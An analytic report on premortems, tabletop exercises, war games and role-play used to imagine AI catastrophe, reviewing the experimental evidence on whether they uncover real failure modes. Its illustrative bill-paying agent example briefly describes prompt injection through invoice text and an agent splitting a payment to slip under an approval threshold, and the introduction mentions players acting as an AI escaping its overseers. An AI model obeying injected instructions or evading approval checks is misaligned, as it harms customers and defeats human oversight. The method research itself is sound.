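# Premortems, war games and tabletop exercises for imagining AI catastrophe

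## What the exercises are and what would show that they work

Governments, research institutes and AI companies run structured exercises in which people imagine an AI catastrophe. In some, a team assumes that a failure has happened and explains how. In others, people sit round a table and respond to a crisis as ministers, executives or engineers, or one of them plays the AI system and tries to escape from the people in charge of it. Many of the scenarios involve loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The organisers hope to find failure modes, the specific ways a system, plan or institution can go wrong, while there is still time to do something about them.

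None of the methods began with AI. Modern war gaming goes back to Prussia in the 1820s. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres, and the chief of the general staff introduced them to the army. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did much of the early work on crisis games about a confrontation with the Soviet Union. The premortem is newer and comes from project management. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in a 2007 article.

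### Four kinds of exercise

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The exercise relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Nobody plays an opponent or decides what each action leads to, because the team starts from a fixed outcome. The team ends up with a list of reasons and, if it acts on them, a changed plan.

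A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants respond, usually in assigned roles, to a crisis that unfolds in stages. The facilitator presents the scenario, leads the discussion and often says what happens next. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, describes a basic version in which the scenario stays constant and the players work as a group through the facilitator's list of problems until they reach a resolution, which they document. The consequences come mostly from the script. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report of what people did, said and concluded. FEMA combines it with an improvement plan that covers strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions. *AP HSEEP TTX in a Box EDT Instructions* explains that evaluators under the same American system work from guides that list "Expected Player Actions". The guides help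 evaluators record that someone forgot an expected step, but evaluators using them can easily miss an idea that nobody expected.

In a war game, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* calls for people who make decisions, friction that makes deciding hard, and consequences that the players must respond to. Determining those consequences is called adjudication, and it can be done by rules, dice, a facilitator's judgement or a mixture. The handbook also allows the players to agree on the likely result, or a computer model to supply it. A good record contains every move, the player's reason for it and the adjudicator's reason for the outcome. Many records fall short. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games at the Hoover Institution, says some games in its archive preserve moves and outcomes well, generally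 those where a stenographer sat with the organisers.

Adversarial role-play asks a participant to play an actor whose aims conflict with everyone else's, such as a saboteur or a rogue AI, and to pursue those aims. It can stand alone or be part of a tabletop exercise or war game. Adjudication tends to be loose because role play pushes a game towards free judgement or consensus. The blog post *Defence wargaming handbook* (2017) reproduces a warning about this from the British handbook. The outcome then depends on what the people in the room find believable. The record, if there is one, is a transcript or notes of what the adversary tried and why.

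Organisers use these labels loosely. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that "wargaming" has no single accepted definition, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper that draws on the AI role-play game Intelligence Rising, notes that most teaching simulations and "serious games" are actually tabletop exercises. It is therefore more useful to ask whether one player's decision could change another player's situation than to rely on an exercise's name.

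### One plan, several exercises

Suppose a software company plans to release an AI agent that pays bills for small businesses. The agent reads a customer's email, matches invoices to orders and sends payments from the customer's bank account. The company expects 5,000 customers in the first month and has three safeguards. The agent needs the customer's approval for any payment above £2,000. A second model flags unusual payments for four human reviewers to check. An off switch cancels the agent's login to the bank.

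For a premortem, the company could follow Klein's steps as listed in *The premortem*. The project manager first takes everyone through the plan. Then she tells them that six months have passed and the release has failed spectacularly. The company has withdrawn the agent, and customers are suing. She does not say what went wrong, because if she named a cause, everyone would spend the next ten minutes explaining that one.

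Each person now writes alone. Klein wants the reasons that people normally keep to themselves out of politeness or office politics. The security engineer writes that a fraudster hid instructions to the agent in the text of an invoice and the agent followed them. The support manager calculates that 5,000 customers making 20 payments a week each make 100,000 payments. If the second model flags 2 per cent of them, the four reviewers receive 2,000 flags a week, or 100 each per working day. At five minutes a flag, each reviewer needs 500 minutes a day but works only 480. She writes that by the third week the reviewers were approving everything. A junior developer who never speaks in planning meetings writes that the off switch cancels the agent's login but not the payments it has already scheduled with the bank.

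Then the project manager reads out one of her reasons, the next person reads one, and they go round until the lists run out. Taking one at a time keeps a confident colleague from listing ten reasons while the developer decides not to speak. Klein reports a similar case, in which a team member on a military software project stayed silent until the premortem, then revealed that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field.

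Klein's steps don't include ranking, but a team with nineteen reasons needs a way to rank them. Here each member scores every reason from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for harm, and the team multiplies the two averages. The exhausted reviewers come top with 4 × 4 = 16, followed by the hidden instructions with 3 × 5 = 15 and the scheduled payments with 2 × 5 = 10. The averages are guesses, so the products are too. The scheduled payments take only an hour to check, so it makes sense to check them first whatever their score.

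The last step is to change the plan. The developer tries the off switch on a test account and finds that scheduled payments still go out, so the company makes the switch cancel those too. It cuts the first release to 2,000 customers, which lowers each reviewer's load to 40 flags a day, and it makes the agent ask before paying any bank account it has not paid before. The company assigns each change to a named person and sets a date for it.

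In a tabletop exercise, the same people would be told that it is Saturday morning and three customers have reported payments to an account they do not recognise. The facilitator asks who picks up the phone. After twenty minutes he adds that the number has reached 140 and a journalist wants a comment. Later he adds that someone has used the off switch and money is still leaving. The discussion shows that only two people may authorise the switch and both are away, that nobody has the bank's weekend number, and that the lawyer and the support manager would tell customers different things. These findings are useful, but the fault in the off switch came up only because the author of the scenario had already thought of it.

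A war game would put two teams in separate rooms. One runs the company and wants growth without scandal. The other plays a fraud ring and wants money. In the first turn, the ring sets up a stationery supplier and sends customers small, honest invoices. The adjudicator tells the company that customers find the approvals tiresome, so the company waives them for any supplier with three months of clean history. In the second turn, the ring finds that its supplier can bill £9,000 without anybody's approval. The adjudicator rolls a die to decide whether the reviewers catch the first large invoice, which they do on a one or a two. Nobody had thought of the waiver when the game began. The company's team created the weakness under pressure, and the other team was in a position to use it. The designer, however, made up the one-in-three chance of catching the invoice.

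A short adversarial role-play could leave out the company's team. One engineer plays the agent, is told to get every invoice paid by Friday, and soon thinks of splitting a £6,000 bill into four payments of £1,500.

### What an exercise can be for

The company might call any of these exercises a success and mean quite different things by it. One purpose is training. If the staff repeat the Saturday exercise and stop the payments in 10 minutes instead of 50, the training worked, even if nobody learned of a new way for the agent to fail. Another purpose is raising awareness, which works if the directors leave worried and approve a bigger security budget. A frightening scenario that could never happen might do this as well as a realistic one, or better.

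Organisers may also want to learn how people make decisions. The Hoover Institution says war games are valuable for understanding the choices that lead to an outcome, and denies that they predict what will happen. The company can learn something from the waiver in the fraud game about how its managers tend to act when customers complain, even if no fraud ring ever turns up. Discovering failure modes is a separate purpose, and it is the one people usually have in mind when they claim that an exercise made an AI system safer. Faster responses, worried directors and insight into managers are useful, but they are not evidence that an exercise discovered failure modes.

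Practitioners have long known that the purposes call for different designs. The British handbook quotes Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College, who in 1966 advised designers to aim a game at providing either decision-making experience or decision-making information. NATO Allied Command Transformation also distinguishes learning games from analytic games, and wants a fuller plan for collecting data from analytic ones. It adds that most games contain elements of both, so the organiser of a good training game will nearly always have some "insights" to report, even if nobody designed the game to produce them.

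In 2020 Ellie Bartels, a RAND specialist in game design, divided games that inform policy more finely, into four types. The table lists them as *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* summarises them, with a version of each for the bill-paying agent.

| Type of game | What it is for | A version for the bill-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Drawing out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop | Bankers, fraud specialists and engineers play through the agent's first year |
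| Alternative conditions | Seeing how different conditions change people's decisions | Two similar teams face the same crisis, one of them with a rival about to launch |
| Innovation | Finding options that break with the status quo | The fraud team scores only for attacks missing from the company's risk list |
| Evaluation | Judging players' actions against a standard | Staff must stop all payments within 15 minutes |

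None of these types of game has the discovery of failure modes as its stated aim. A system exploration game comes fairly close, but it collects what experts already believe, so it will not expose a mistaken belief that they all share. An alternative conditions game needs at least two runs that differ in a known way, so a single session cannot be one. An evaluation game finds departures from a standard that somebody wrote beforehand. The innovation game looks the most promising, provided that the adversary's side comes up with the new options, since a new option for the fraud team is a new failure mode for the company.

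Even then, an exercise produces provisional findings, not confirmed faults. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* tells sponsors that broad questions tend to yield topics for further analysis and focused questions tend to yield hypotheses.

### Schelling's argument and the objection to it

The best-known argument that people can discover things through games that they would miss by careful thought alone comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a 1987 essay, quoted at length in the blog post *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), he argued that no amount of rigour or imagination lets a person "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem. He granted that games also captivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, but he did not think these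 benefits gave any reason, in principle, why plain analysis could not reach the same results.

Somebody else has to supply them, preferably somebody who is not trying to help. Schelling had worked this out by 1964, in an exchange of drafts at RAND that *Perception and misperception in gaming* (2010) and its companion posts describe. He wrote that a game needs at least two separate decision centres, neither of which knows what the other is planning. Bluffs, misread signals and false impressions of what the other side has done arise by themselves only under that condition. He also compared the designer of a plan to an artist who has hidden a face in a drawing. The artist cannot tell how hard the face is to see, because he put it there, so he has to show the drawing to another person.

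The same blog gives an example of this mechanism. Jon Alterman, a Middle East scholar, played on the American team in a policy game with several teams. By the third move, his team believed that it had a plan and that its allies were following its lead. Afterwards, the allies explained that they had acted on their own interests throughout, that American moves had rarely influenced them, and that some had made it harder to comply with American wishes. This is one player's recollection, but the American team probably could not have discovered the mistake by talking among themselves, because it was about what other people were thinking. *Wargames as Data* (2023) makes a similar point about research methods, arguing that computer models leave out human decisions and surveys leave out strategic play between people.

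Schelling's theorem establishes that one person's list has gaps, but not that a game will fill them or that only a game could. A colleague who reads the plan also has a different list. The argument specific to games is that some weaknesses, like the waiver, arise only when two sides respond to each other.

The standing objection is that a game can yield only what its designers, players and rules already contain. This is nearly true of games with fixed rules. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, observed that players of such games cannot normally explore a branch that the designer did not include. Games with looser rules are limited instead by what the adjudicator finds plausible and what the players know. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that war games are only as good as their participants. Robert Levine, Schelling's opponent in the 1964 exchange,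 complained of "ersatz people", players who do not share the characteristics of those they stand in for. The complaint is stronger when the role is a rogue AI. A security engineer can probably play a fraudster fairly well, but nobody has experience of being an AI system more capable than its makers, so a person who plays one will supply human ideas about what it would want and try.

A recent trial with AI players suggests that one line of a game's design may change its outcome. In an essay in War on the Rocks, a group of war gamers describe a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI models. In two versions, the players chose their own aims and found ways out of the crisis. In a third, the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched. The group ran each version only a few times and say they cannot separate the effect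 of the objective from other explanations. They add that more runs of one model would not settle the question, because every copy has the same biases and repetition only measures them more precisely.

But there is some evidence that games do not simply reproduce their designers' expectations. A veteran of early American crisis games told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that he had thought it would be easy to generate situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. His first game was set at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, because he expected the important events to happen there. After many games, little of importance had ever happened there. The anecdote doesn't show whether the players were behaving as leaders would or only as people do when they know they are in a game.

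The objection seems to hold for individual facts but not for combinations of them. Everybody in the fraud game knew that customers dislike approvals and that criminals can pose as suppliers, but nobody had put the two together until they played the game. The game could not show that the combination would work against the real reviewers and the real bank, so the company has to check that outside the game.

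### Added discovery

An added discovery, then, is a real failure mode that an exercise reveals and that the same people would have missed if they had spent the same time on another method. A claim of added discovery has to pass three tests.

The failure mode must be new to the participants. Their memories are a poor test of this, because after a good discussion people feel either that they always knew about a failure or that they had never thought of it. The organisers can instead ask everyone to list the failures they expect before the exercise, then compare those lists with the failures it identifies. A failure mode still counts if people outside the exercise already know about it. For example, a minister may learn of one that every engineer knows, and this matters for the minister's plans.

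It must also be real, meaning that the actual system, plan or institution can fail that way. The strongest evidence is a reproduction, like the developer's trial of the off switch on a test account, or a later incident of the same kind. An independent expert's opinion that the failure is plausible is weaker evidence, and agreement among the players is weaker still, because they have just spent a day playing out the scenario. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that war games are not validation tools by themselves, which implies that a game alone cannot show that a failure is real.

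A comparison method must also have missed the problem. This is the hardest condition to meet, because people who have found a problem in one exercise can't do the other without already knowing about it. In practice, researchers randomly assign similar people to one method or the other, as Gallop and Bischoff did in 2016 when they compared premortem teams with brainstorming teams on a historical case with known surprises. The result depends heavily on the comparison method, since an exercise may do better than an hour of open discussion but worse than an hour of reading incident reports.

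The three tests apply to an exercise's findings, so they can be used even if war gaming itself is an art that nobody can evaluate systematically. A finding about an off switch, for example, is true or false regardless of how much art went into the game that produced it. Many professional war gamers do consider their work an art of this kind, according to *wargaming research*, a scholar's page on the method.

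Reports of exercises often give the number of risks the participants identified instead. Suppose the bill-paying company runs a long premortem and lists 60 failures. Fourteen repeat others in different words, and 31 of the remaining 46 were on the lists that people handed in beforehand, so 15 are new. The engineers find that nine of these need access the agent does not have, which leaves six real ones. A second team of similar people, which spent the same afternoon in an ordinary brainstorm, wrote down four of the six, so the premortem added two. Another company's team might list 25 failures and end up adding three. The totals of 60 and 25 don't show which afternoon was better spent. The best-known statistic in favour of the premortem, a rise of about 30 per cent in the number of reasons given in a 1989 experiment, has the same limitation. *The premortem* points out that the experimenters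 did not assess the quality of the reasons.

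## Controlled experiments on premortems

### The 30 per cent claim

The 30 per cent figure comes from *Back to the Future* (1989), a paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events and separately varied two features that ordinary hindsight combines, time (whether the event was in the past or the future) and certainty (whether it was certain or only possible).

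Applying their design to the bill-paying agent would require four groups. The first would explain why the release failed last spring. The second would explain why it might have failed last spring, without being told the result. The third would explain why it might fail by next spring. The fourth, the only one doing a premortem, would imagine that next spring has come and the release has failed, and explain why.

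In the first experiment, certainty made a large difference and time made little. People explaining a certain event wrote longer explanations, and more of their reasons were specific events rather than general conditions. For instance, "a fraudster hid instructions in an invoice" is an event, while "small firms are easy targets" is a condition. *The premortem* puts the increase in the number of reasons at about 30 per cent. A second experiment suggested that certainty changes the type of explanation people choose, not how long they spend on it. The results therefore support telling a team that its plan has failed instead of asking how it might fail. They give much less support to the idea that mentally travelling into the future helps.

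In four experiments, Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012, *Prototypical prospection*) found that people picture future events as more typical of their kind than past events. The experiments did not test premortems, but the result suggests that a team imagining its project's future could list the standard ways in which projects fail and miss what is unusual about its own.

The experiments became famous through Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), in the *Harvard Business Review*. In the article's only sentence on research, Klein writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Mitchell and her colleagues had counted reasons without checking whether any were correct.

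Suppose one team is asked what might go wrong and lists ten reasons, four of them real, while a similar team does a premortem and lists thirteen. If the three extra reasons are all real, the premortem has raised the number of real reasons from four to seven, but if none are, the number is still four and the real share of the list has dropped from 40 per cent to 31. The 1989 result is compatible with either outcome.

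Other publications repeated the claim without the correction. The *HBR Guide to Project Management* reprints Klein's article with the claim intact. In 2017 the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, recommended the method across the department's sites. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* cites Klein's article and attaches it at the back, but changes the claim to an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. Miller, who led an outside team reviewing military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, stayed closer to the research, stating that people generally find it easier to come up with plausible reasons for a future event if they imagine that it has already occurred.

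### Klein's method and its misuse

Klein's own case for the premortem depends less on memory or imagination than on people's willingness to speak up. He thinks that projects fail partly because people who know about a weakness keep quiet while the plan can still be changed. Announcing that the project has already failed makes it safe to name the weakness, since nobody is predicting failure any more. His examples fit this account. In the military software project from the previous section, the silent team member's worry about laptops led the developers to disclose that they had already built a shortcut that solved the problem, which they had been reluctant to mention. In another organisation, a senior executive pointed out that the team had no time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, a problem nobody had raised in a 90-minute kickoff meeting.

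In both stories, someone in the room already had the information, and the exercise prompted them to share it. That is valuable to a team, and it can count as added discovery if the rest of the team did not know. But neither story includes a comparison with another method. A manager who had asked everyone to write down one awkward fact about the project might also have heard about the laptops.

McDermott (2023) describes Klein demonstrating the problem at a masterclass in 2022. He gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away. She also recalls feeling pressure at her first premortem, some twenty years earlier, to say something insightful to show that she belonged. Such pressure can get people to speak up, but it can also lead them to add reasons that nobody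 much believes.

Klein has since complained that people misuse the method. His 2019 manuscript with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, is about its misuse on Wall Street. The 2007 article had already made the distinction that matters most for experiments, which is that the leader of an ordinary critique asks what might go wrong, while the leader of a premortem asks what did go wrong. Many meetings called premortems probably ask what might go wrong, so a trial of them would not test Klein's method. Klein has also changed the method. His online course, ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, adds a technique for ranking failure modes, a "Success Scan" for planning towards a goal, and a version that weighs the risks of a plan against the risks of doing nothing.

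Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government, the results of a premortem, or just the news that somebody held one, may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. Some participants may also use the exercise to water down a plan or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. For these reasons, the two have run premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This is understandable, but it means outsiders have to rely on their account. Miller reports that in a couple of dozen concept reviews, the team always learned something new from a premortem. Without lists of what the team believed before and after, nobody can tell how much of what it learned was new or true.

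### Confidence in a flu plan

The most cited experiment on the full method, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), measured people's confidence in a plan. The researchers gave 178 university students a plan for handling an H1N1 flu epidemic and divided them among five conditions, which included a premortem, listing pros and cons, listing only cons, and an ordinary critique. The students rated their confidence in the plan, evaluated it by their assigned method, and later wrote solutions to the problems they had raised.

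*The premortem* reports that confidence fell about twice as much after the premortem as after either kind of list. It also recovered most in the premortem group once the students had written solutions. Veinott and her colleagues attribute the fall to the certainty that the plan has failed and the exclusive attention to reasons for failure. Students who listed only cons also thought only about problems, so the larger fall after the premortem suggests that certainty contributes to the effect.

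Making planners less confident could be valuable, since many are too confident, but a fall in confidence does not show that anybody found a real failure. Suppose the managers of the bill-paying company rate their plan at 85 out of 100, hold a premortem and then rate it at 65. They would feel the same unease whether the failures they listed were real or required access that the agent does not have. An important discovery can also leave the rating unchanged. The fault in the off switch took an hour to find and fix, and the managers might have been as confident after the premortem as before it.

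The recovery in confidence is just as hard to interpret. A written solution improves a plan only if somebody adopts it and it works. The students could have regained their confidence by writing down measures that would fail in a real epidemic. Because no epidemic followed, their ratings could not be checked, and the experiment cannot show whether the lower or the restored confidence was more accurate.

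Confidence also responds to factors unrelated to the plan. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure, before an exam or just after learning their grades. The effect depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. A student who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely. If the same happens in a premortem, stopping after three good reasons for failure could lower a team's confidence more than pressing for twelve, even though the team would have found fewer problems.

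### Cadets and worst cases

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a field experiment by researchers at Michigan Technological University with 48 members of the university's ROTC, the American programme that trains students as military officers. Small teams worked on six unfamiliar challenges, using a short premortem on half of them and their usual way of checking a plan on the other half. With the premortem, the teams made fewer errors, got stuck on a single approach less often and took no longer overall. A later account of the field exercises gives the number of cadets as 52 and reports the same pattern of results.

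This is in some ways the best evidence that a premortem is useful. The errors were real, the premortem was compared with the usual military procedure, which is a serious alternative, and the same teams used both methods, so differences in talent between teams matter less. But it is indirect evidence that premortems help teams discover possible failures. A team could make fewer errors because it had foreseen them, or because the exercise made its members slow down and listen to each other. Telling these apart would require matching the failures each team wrote down with the errors it went on to make or avoid.

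The Michigan researchers then tried a harder comparison, in which some participants described the worst case for their plan instead of doing a premortem. Both methods direct attention to disaster, so comparing them helps to show whether assuming failure adds anything to plain pessimism. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced no significant difference in the number of reasons or solutions. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan in person, alone or in groups, and those doing the premortem gave more reasons. Groups wrote more solutions than individuals.

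On the 30 per cent claim, we would expect the premortem to produce more reasons in both experiments. The results may have differed because people who know a plan well can list its problems under any instruction, while the premortem helps more with a plan that is new to them. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is a guess. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different categories of reasons, and in the engineering task the categories of solutions differed too. For discovering possible failures, these differences may matter more than the number of reasons. If each method turns up kinds of failure that the other misses, a team with two hours might do better to spend one hour on each than both on the method that produces more reasons. The categories still do not show which reasons were real.

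### A torpedo and its black swans

Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment comes closest to measuring added discovery. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. According to *The premortem*, each team first received training in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

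The scenario came from a historical project that had suffered "black swans", hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events that the people running it had missed. A panel of senior faculty checked which of these events each team had named, without knowing which method the team had used. The panel also scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and every proposed change for creativity and usefulness. An item counted as a quality risk or a quality change only if it scored above 70 on both scales.

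Given the same time and the same plan, the premortem teams produced more quality risks and better changes to the plan than the brainstorming teams. They also named more of the black swans, which were events that had really happened. The experiment therefore provides direct evidence on whether a failure was real and whether another method would have missed it. It provides weaker evidence on whether the failure was new to the participants, because they didn't list the failures they expected beforehand. An engineer might have recognised the torpedo, although random assignment should have spread such people across both methods.

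The small number of teams is one reason for caution. People in a team influence each other, so the number of teams matters more than the number of people, and 101 people in teams of four to six make between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each method. All the teams also worked on the same plan with the same set of surprises. Gallop's dissertation on the research, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes the premortem as superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it was not superior in all of them. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the premortem made the difference. If the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, they wrote alone before they talked, and a team that brainstormed in silence first might have done as well.

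Gallop and Bischoff credit how a premortem lets people disagree. Observers counted how often team members offered new risks, built on each other's ideas, gave a different perspective or criticised an idea. This fits Klein's explanation but doesn't separate it from other explanations, because the teams differed in their instructions as well as their behaviour.

Records from real projects show that a successful premortem can still miss risks. The contractors' group EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, which had identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. It concluded that the method elicits risks "far more efficiently" than others, but it ran no comparison in which another method was used first. On the projects that had reached a formal risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks came from the premortem. The other 112, or 26 per cent, came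 only from later reviews, in which staff worked through each part of the project with guide lists. The reviewers had more information, but the premortems had already found the risks that were easiest to think of. Even so, the reviews found high, moderate and low risks in similar proportions to the premortems.

### Weak and null results

*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest body of experiments, with 2,345 participants across three preregistered studies and a pilot. In the first study, 937 people predicted basketball playoff results. In the second, 708 made fantasy football predictions, and in the third, 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people tried to solve anagrams. Participants made a prediction or set a goal and then, in most conditions, wrote at least two reasons for an imagined outcome. Some imagined failure, some imagined success,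 which the researchers call a "preparade", and some imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. In a further condition, people did nothing at this stage. Everyone could then act to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction.

The premortem lowered confidence, as it had in the flu experiment, most clearly when compared with imagining success. It also led people to attribute more of their future failure to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less to their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the other participants to act to prevent failure.

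Gandhi and her colleagues call the change in blame a self-serving bias. That may be too quick, because a person who wrongly predicts a basketball result has often been unlucky, and the people who imagined success may have given themselves too much credit. Nobody can say which group was further off without knowing the true causes. But the pattern matters for discovery either way, because a team can't fix causes outside its control. Two of the sample reasons in Klein's article are of this type. One executive blamed an imagined failure on the CEO's retirement, and another blamed it on a government agency revising its policies.

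The finding on action is a more serious problem for the method, because Klein's last step is to change the plan. These participants worked alone, online, on personal predictions and goals, without a manager to collect the reasons and assign the repairs. An organised team might do better, but the evidence from such teams is mixed. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through a year-long project to make a video game. Each team held a premortem early on, and on average they found 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to reduce the danger. One of the main reasons was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branches, yet few teams then scaled their designs back. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether teams without a premortem would have cut even less.

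In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to evaluate a plan that gave everyone at their university five days to change an email password after a possible security breach. Some assumed that the plan had failed catastrophically, some assumed that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, and the difference between the conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.024). The students' ratings of how well they understood the plan followed a similar pattern but missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077). No condition consisted of ordinary brainstorming, although the study is sometimes described as a test of premortems against it.

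In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group. The researchers had predicted that groups would lose more confidence, but they found no significant difference. The poster reports F = 0.85 and p = 0.772. These figures are inconsistent, since an F of 0.85 would give a p of about 0.36, but the result is null either way. It is only weak evidence that groups and individuals are equivalent, because with about 21 people in each condition, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, nearly 0.9 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that a small change in procedure led to "better idea generation", but the outcomes they reported were confidence and understanding. They left reasons, solutions and forecasts to later studies.

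The literature is small and mixed. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, published in 2015, discusses the premortem as a possible remedy for overconfidence but reports finding no empirical evidence for it, five years after the flu experiment. Many of the studies also involved the same researchers. Klein, who devised the method, co-authored the flu experiment, and Veinott worked on that experiment, the password experiments and the study of game developers. This overlap does not make the results wrong, but it gives extra weight to the torpedo experiment and Gandhi's studies, which came from other groups and point in different directions.

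### Premortems by language models

Much of the newest work uses language models instead of people. *InvThink* (2025) applies what its subtitle calls "premortem reasoning" to make language models safer. *PreFlect* (2026) concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Agents usually reflect on a mistake only after making it, and the record of failed attempts and repairs can confuse their later decisions. With PreFlect, the agent reviews its plan for risks and changes it to avoid them before acting. *PreFlect* acknowledges that future failures are inherently difficult to anticipate, so it also lets the agent revise its plan during the task.

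Evidence that this improves an agent's performance would not show that a human team finds more real failures with a model's help. A model's list might give the team ideas that it lacked, or it might lead everyone to focus on explaining one cause, as happens when a careless project manager names a cause at the start.

People can't forget one method before they try another, but researchers can avoid this problem by testing a model instead. They can run the same model once with a premortem, once with a worst-case prompt and once with a plain request for risks, with no memory carried between runs, and compare the lists. They would still need a case with known failures that was not in the model's training data, and the result might not apply to people.

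The table covers the experiments that had a comparison condition. The last column refers to the three tests from the previous section: whether a failure was new to the participants, whether it was real, and whether the comparison method missed it.

| Study | Task | Sample | Comparison | Outcome measured | Result | Tests it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) | Explaining events | Participants in two experiments | Uncertain events; past or future setting | Number and type of reasons | About 30% more reasons for certain events; little effect of time | None |
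| Veinott and colleagues | Flu epidemic plan | 178 students | Four other conditions, including pros and cons, cons only and critique | Confidence | Largest fall, then largest recovery | None |
| *Premortem light* | Six field challenges | 48 cadets (52 in a later account) | Usual plan evaluation | Errors, fixation, time | Fewer errors, less fixation, no extra time | None directly; errors were real but not matched to predictions |
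| Michigan worst-case experiment, own plan | Engineering task | 72 people | Worst-case method | Reasons and solutions | No significant difference in number; different categories | Missed by comparison, in part |
| Michigan worst-case experiment, unfamiliar plan | Complex plan | 82 people, alone or in groups | Worst-case method | Reasons and solutions | More reasons with the premortem; different categories of reasons | Missed by comparison, in part |
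| Gallop and colleagues | Torpedo upgrade | 101 managers and engineers in teams | Brainstorming | Panel scores; historical black swans named | Premortem better on quality risks, changes and black swans | Real; missed by comparison |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Basketball, football, health goals, anagrams | 937, 708, 615 and 85 people | Imagined success, neutral reflection or no exercise | Confidence, blame, action | Lower confidence, more outside blame, no difference in action | None |
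| Keysor and colleagues, first experiment | Password plan | 53 students | Imagined success; unrelated task | Confidence, understanding | Larger fall in confidence; understanding not significant | None |
| Keysor and colleagues, second experiment | Password plan | 43 students | Premortem alone or in a group | Confidence, understanding | No significant difference | None |

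## Controlled experiments on role-play and war games

### Acting out a conflict or thinking about it

Schelling claimed that separate sides, responding to each other, bring out things one person's analysis would miss. Trials of premortems cannot test this claim because a premortem team has no opponent. The closest test comes from research on forecasting. If acting out a conflict shows how the parties will respond to each other, people who act out a real dispute should predict its outcome correctly more often than people who only read about it.

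The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong made this comparison several times. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each conflict, everyone received the same description and list of possible decisions. Some people, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought the parties had made, which Green calls unaided judgement. Twenty-one experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, did the same task by email. Other students each took a role, met the other characters and argued until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

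In one role-play, ten students formed the policy committee of a steel company that had to decide whether to buy new plants. In another, two negotiators for the nurses met two hospital managers, and a mediator joined if they had not agreed within 30 minutes. Averaged over the six conflicts, the role-plays matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided judges 28 per cent. Picking at random from the lists would have matched it 27 per cent of the time.

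One of the six conflicts was unusual because no opposing parties met in the role-play. It set a drug company against the consumers of one of its drugs, but only the company's directors appeared. The game theorists forecast it more accurately than the role-players, with 84 per cent correct against 76 per cent. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, left this conflict out and added three new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

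| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company considers new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
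| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
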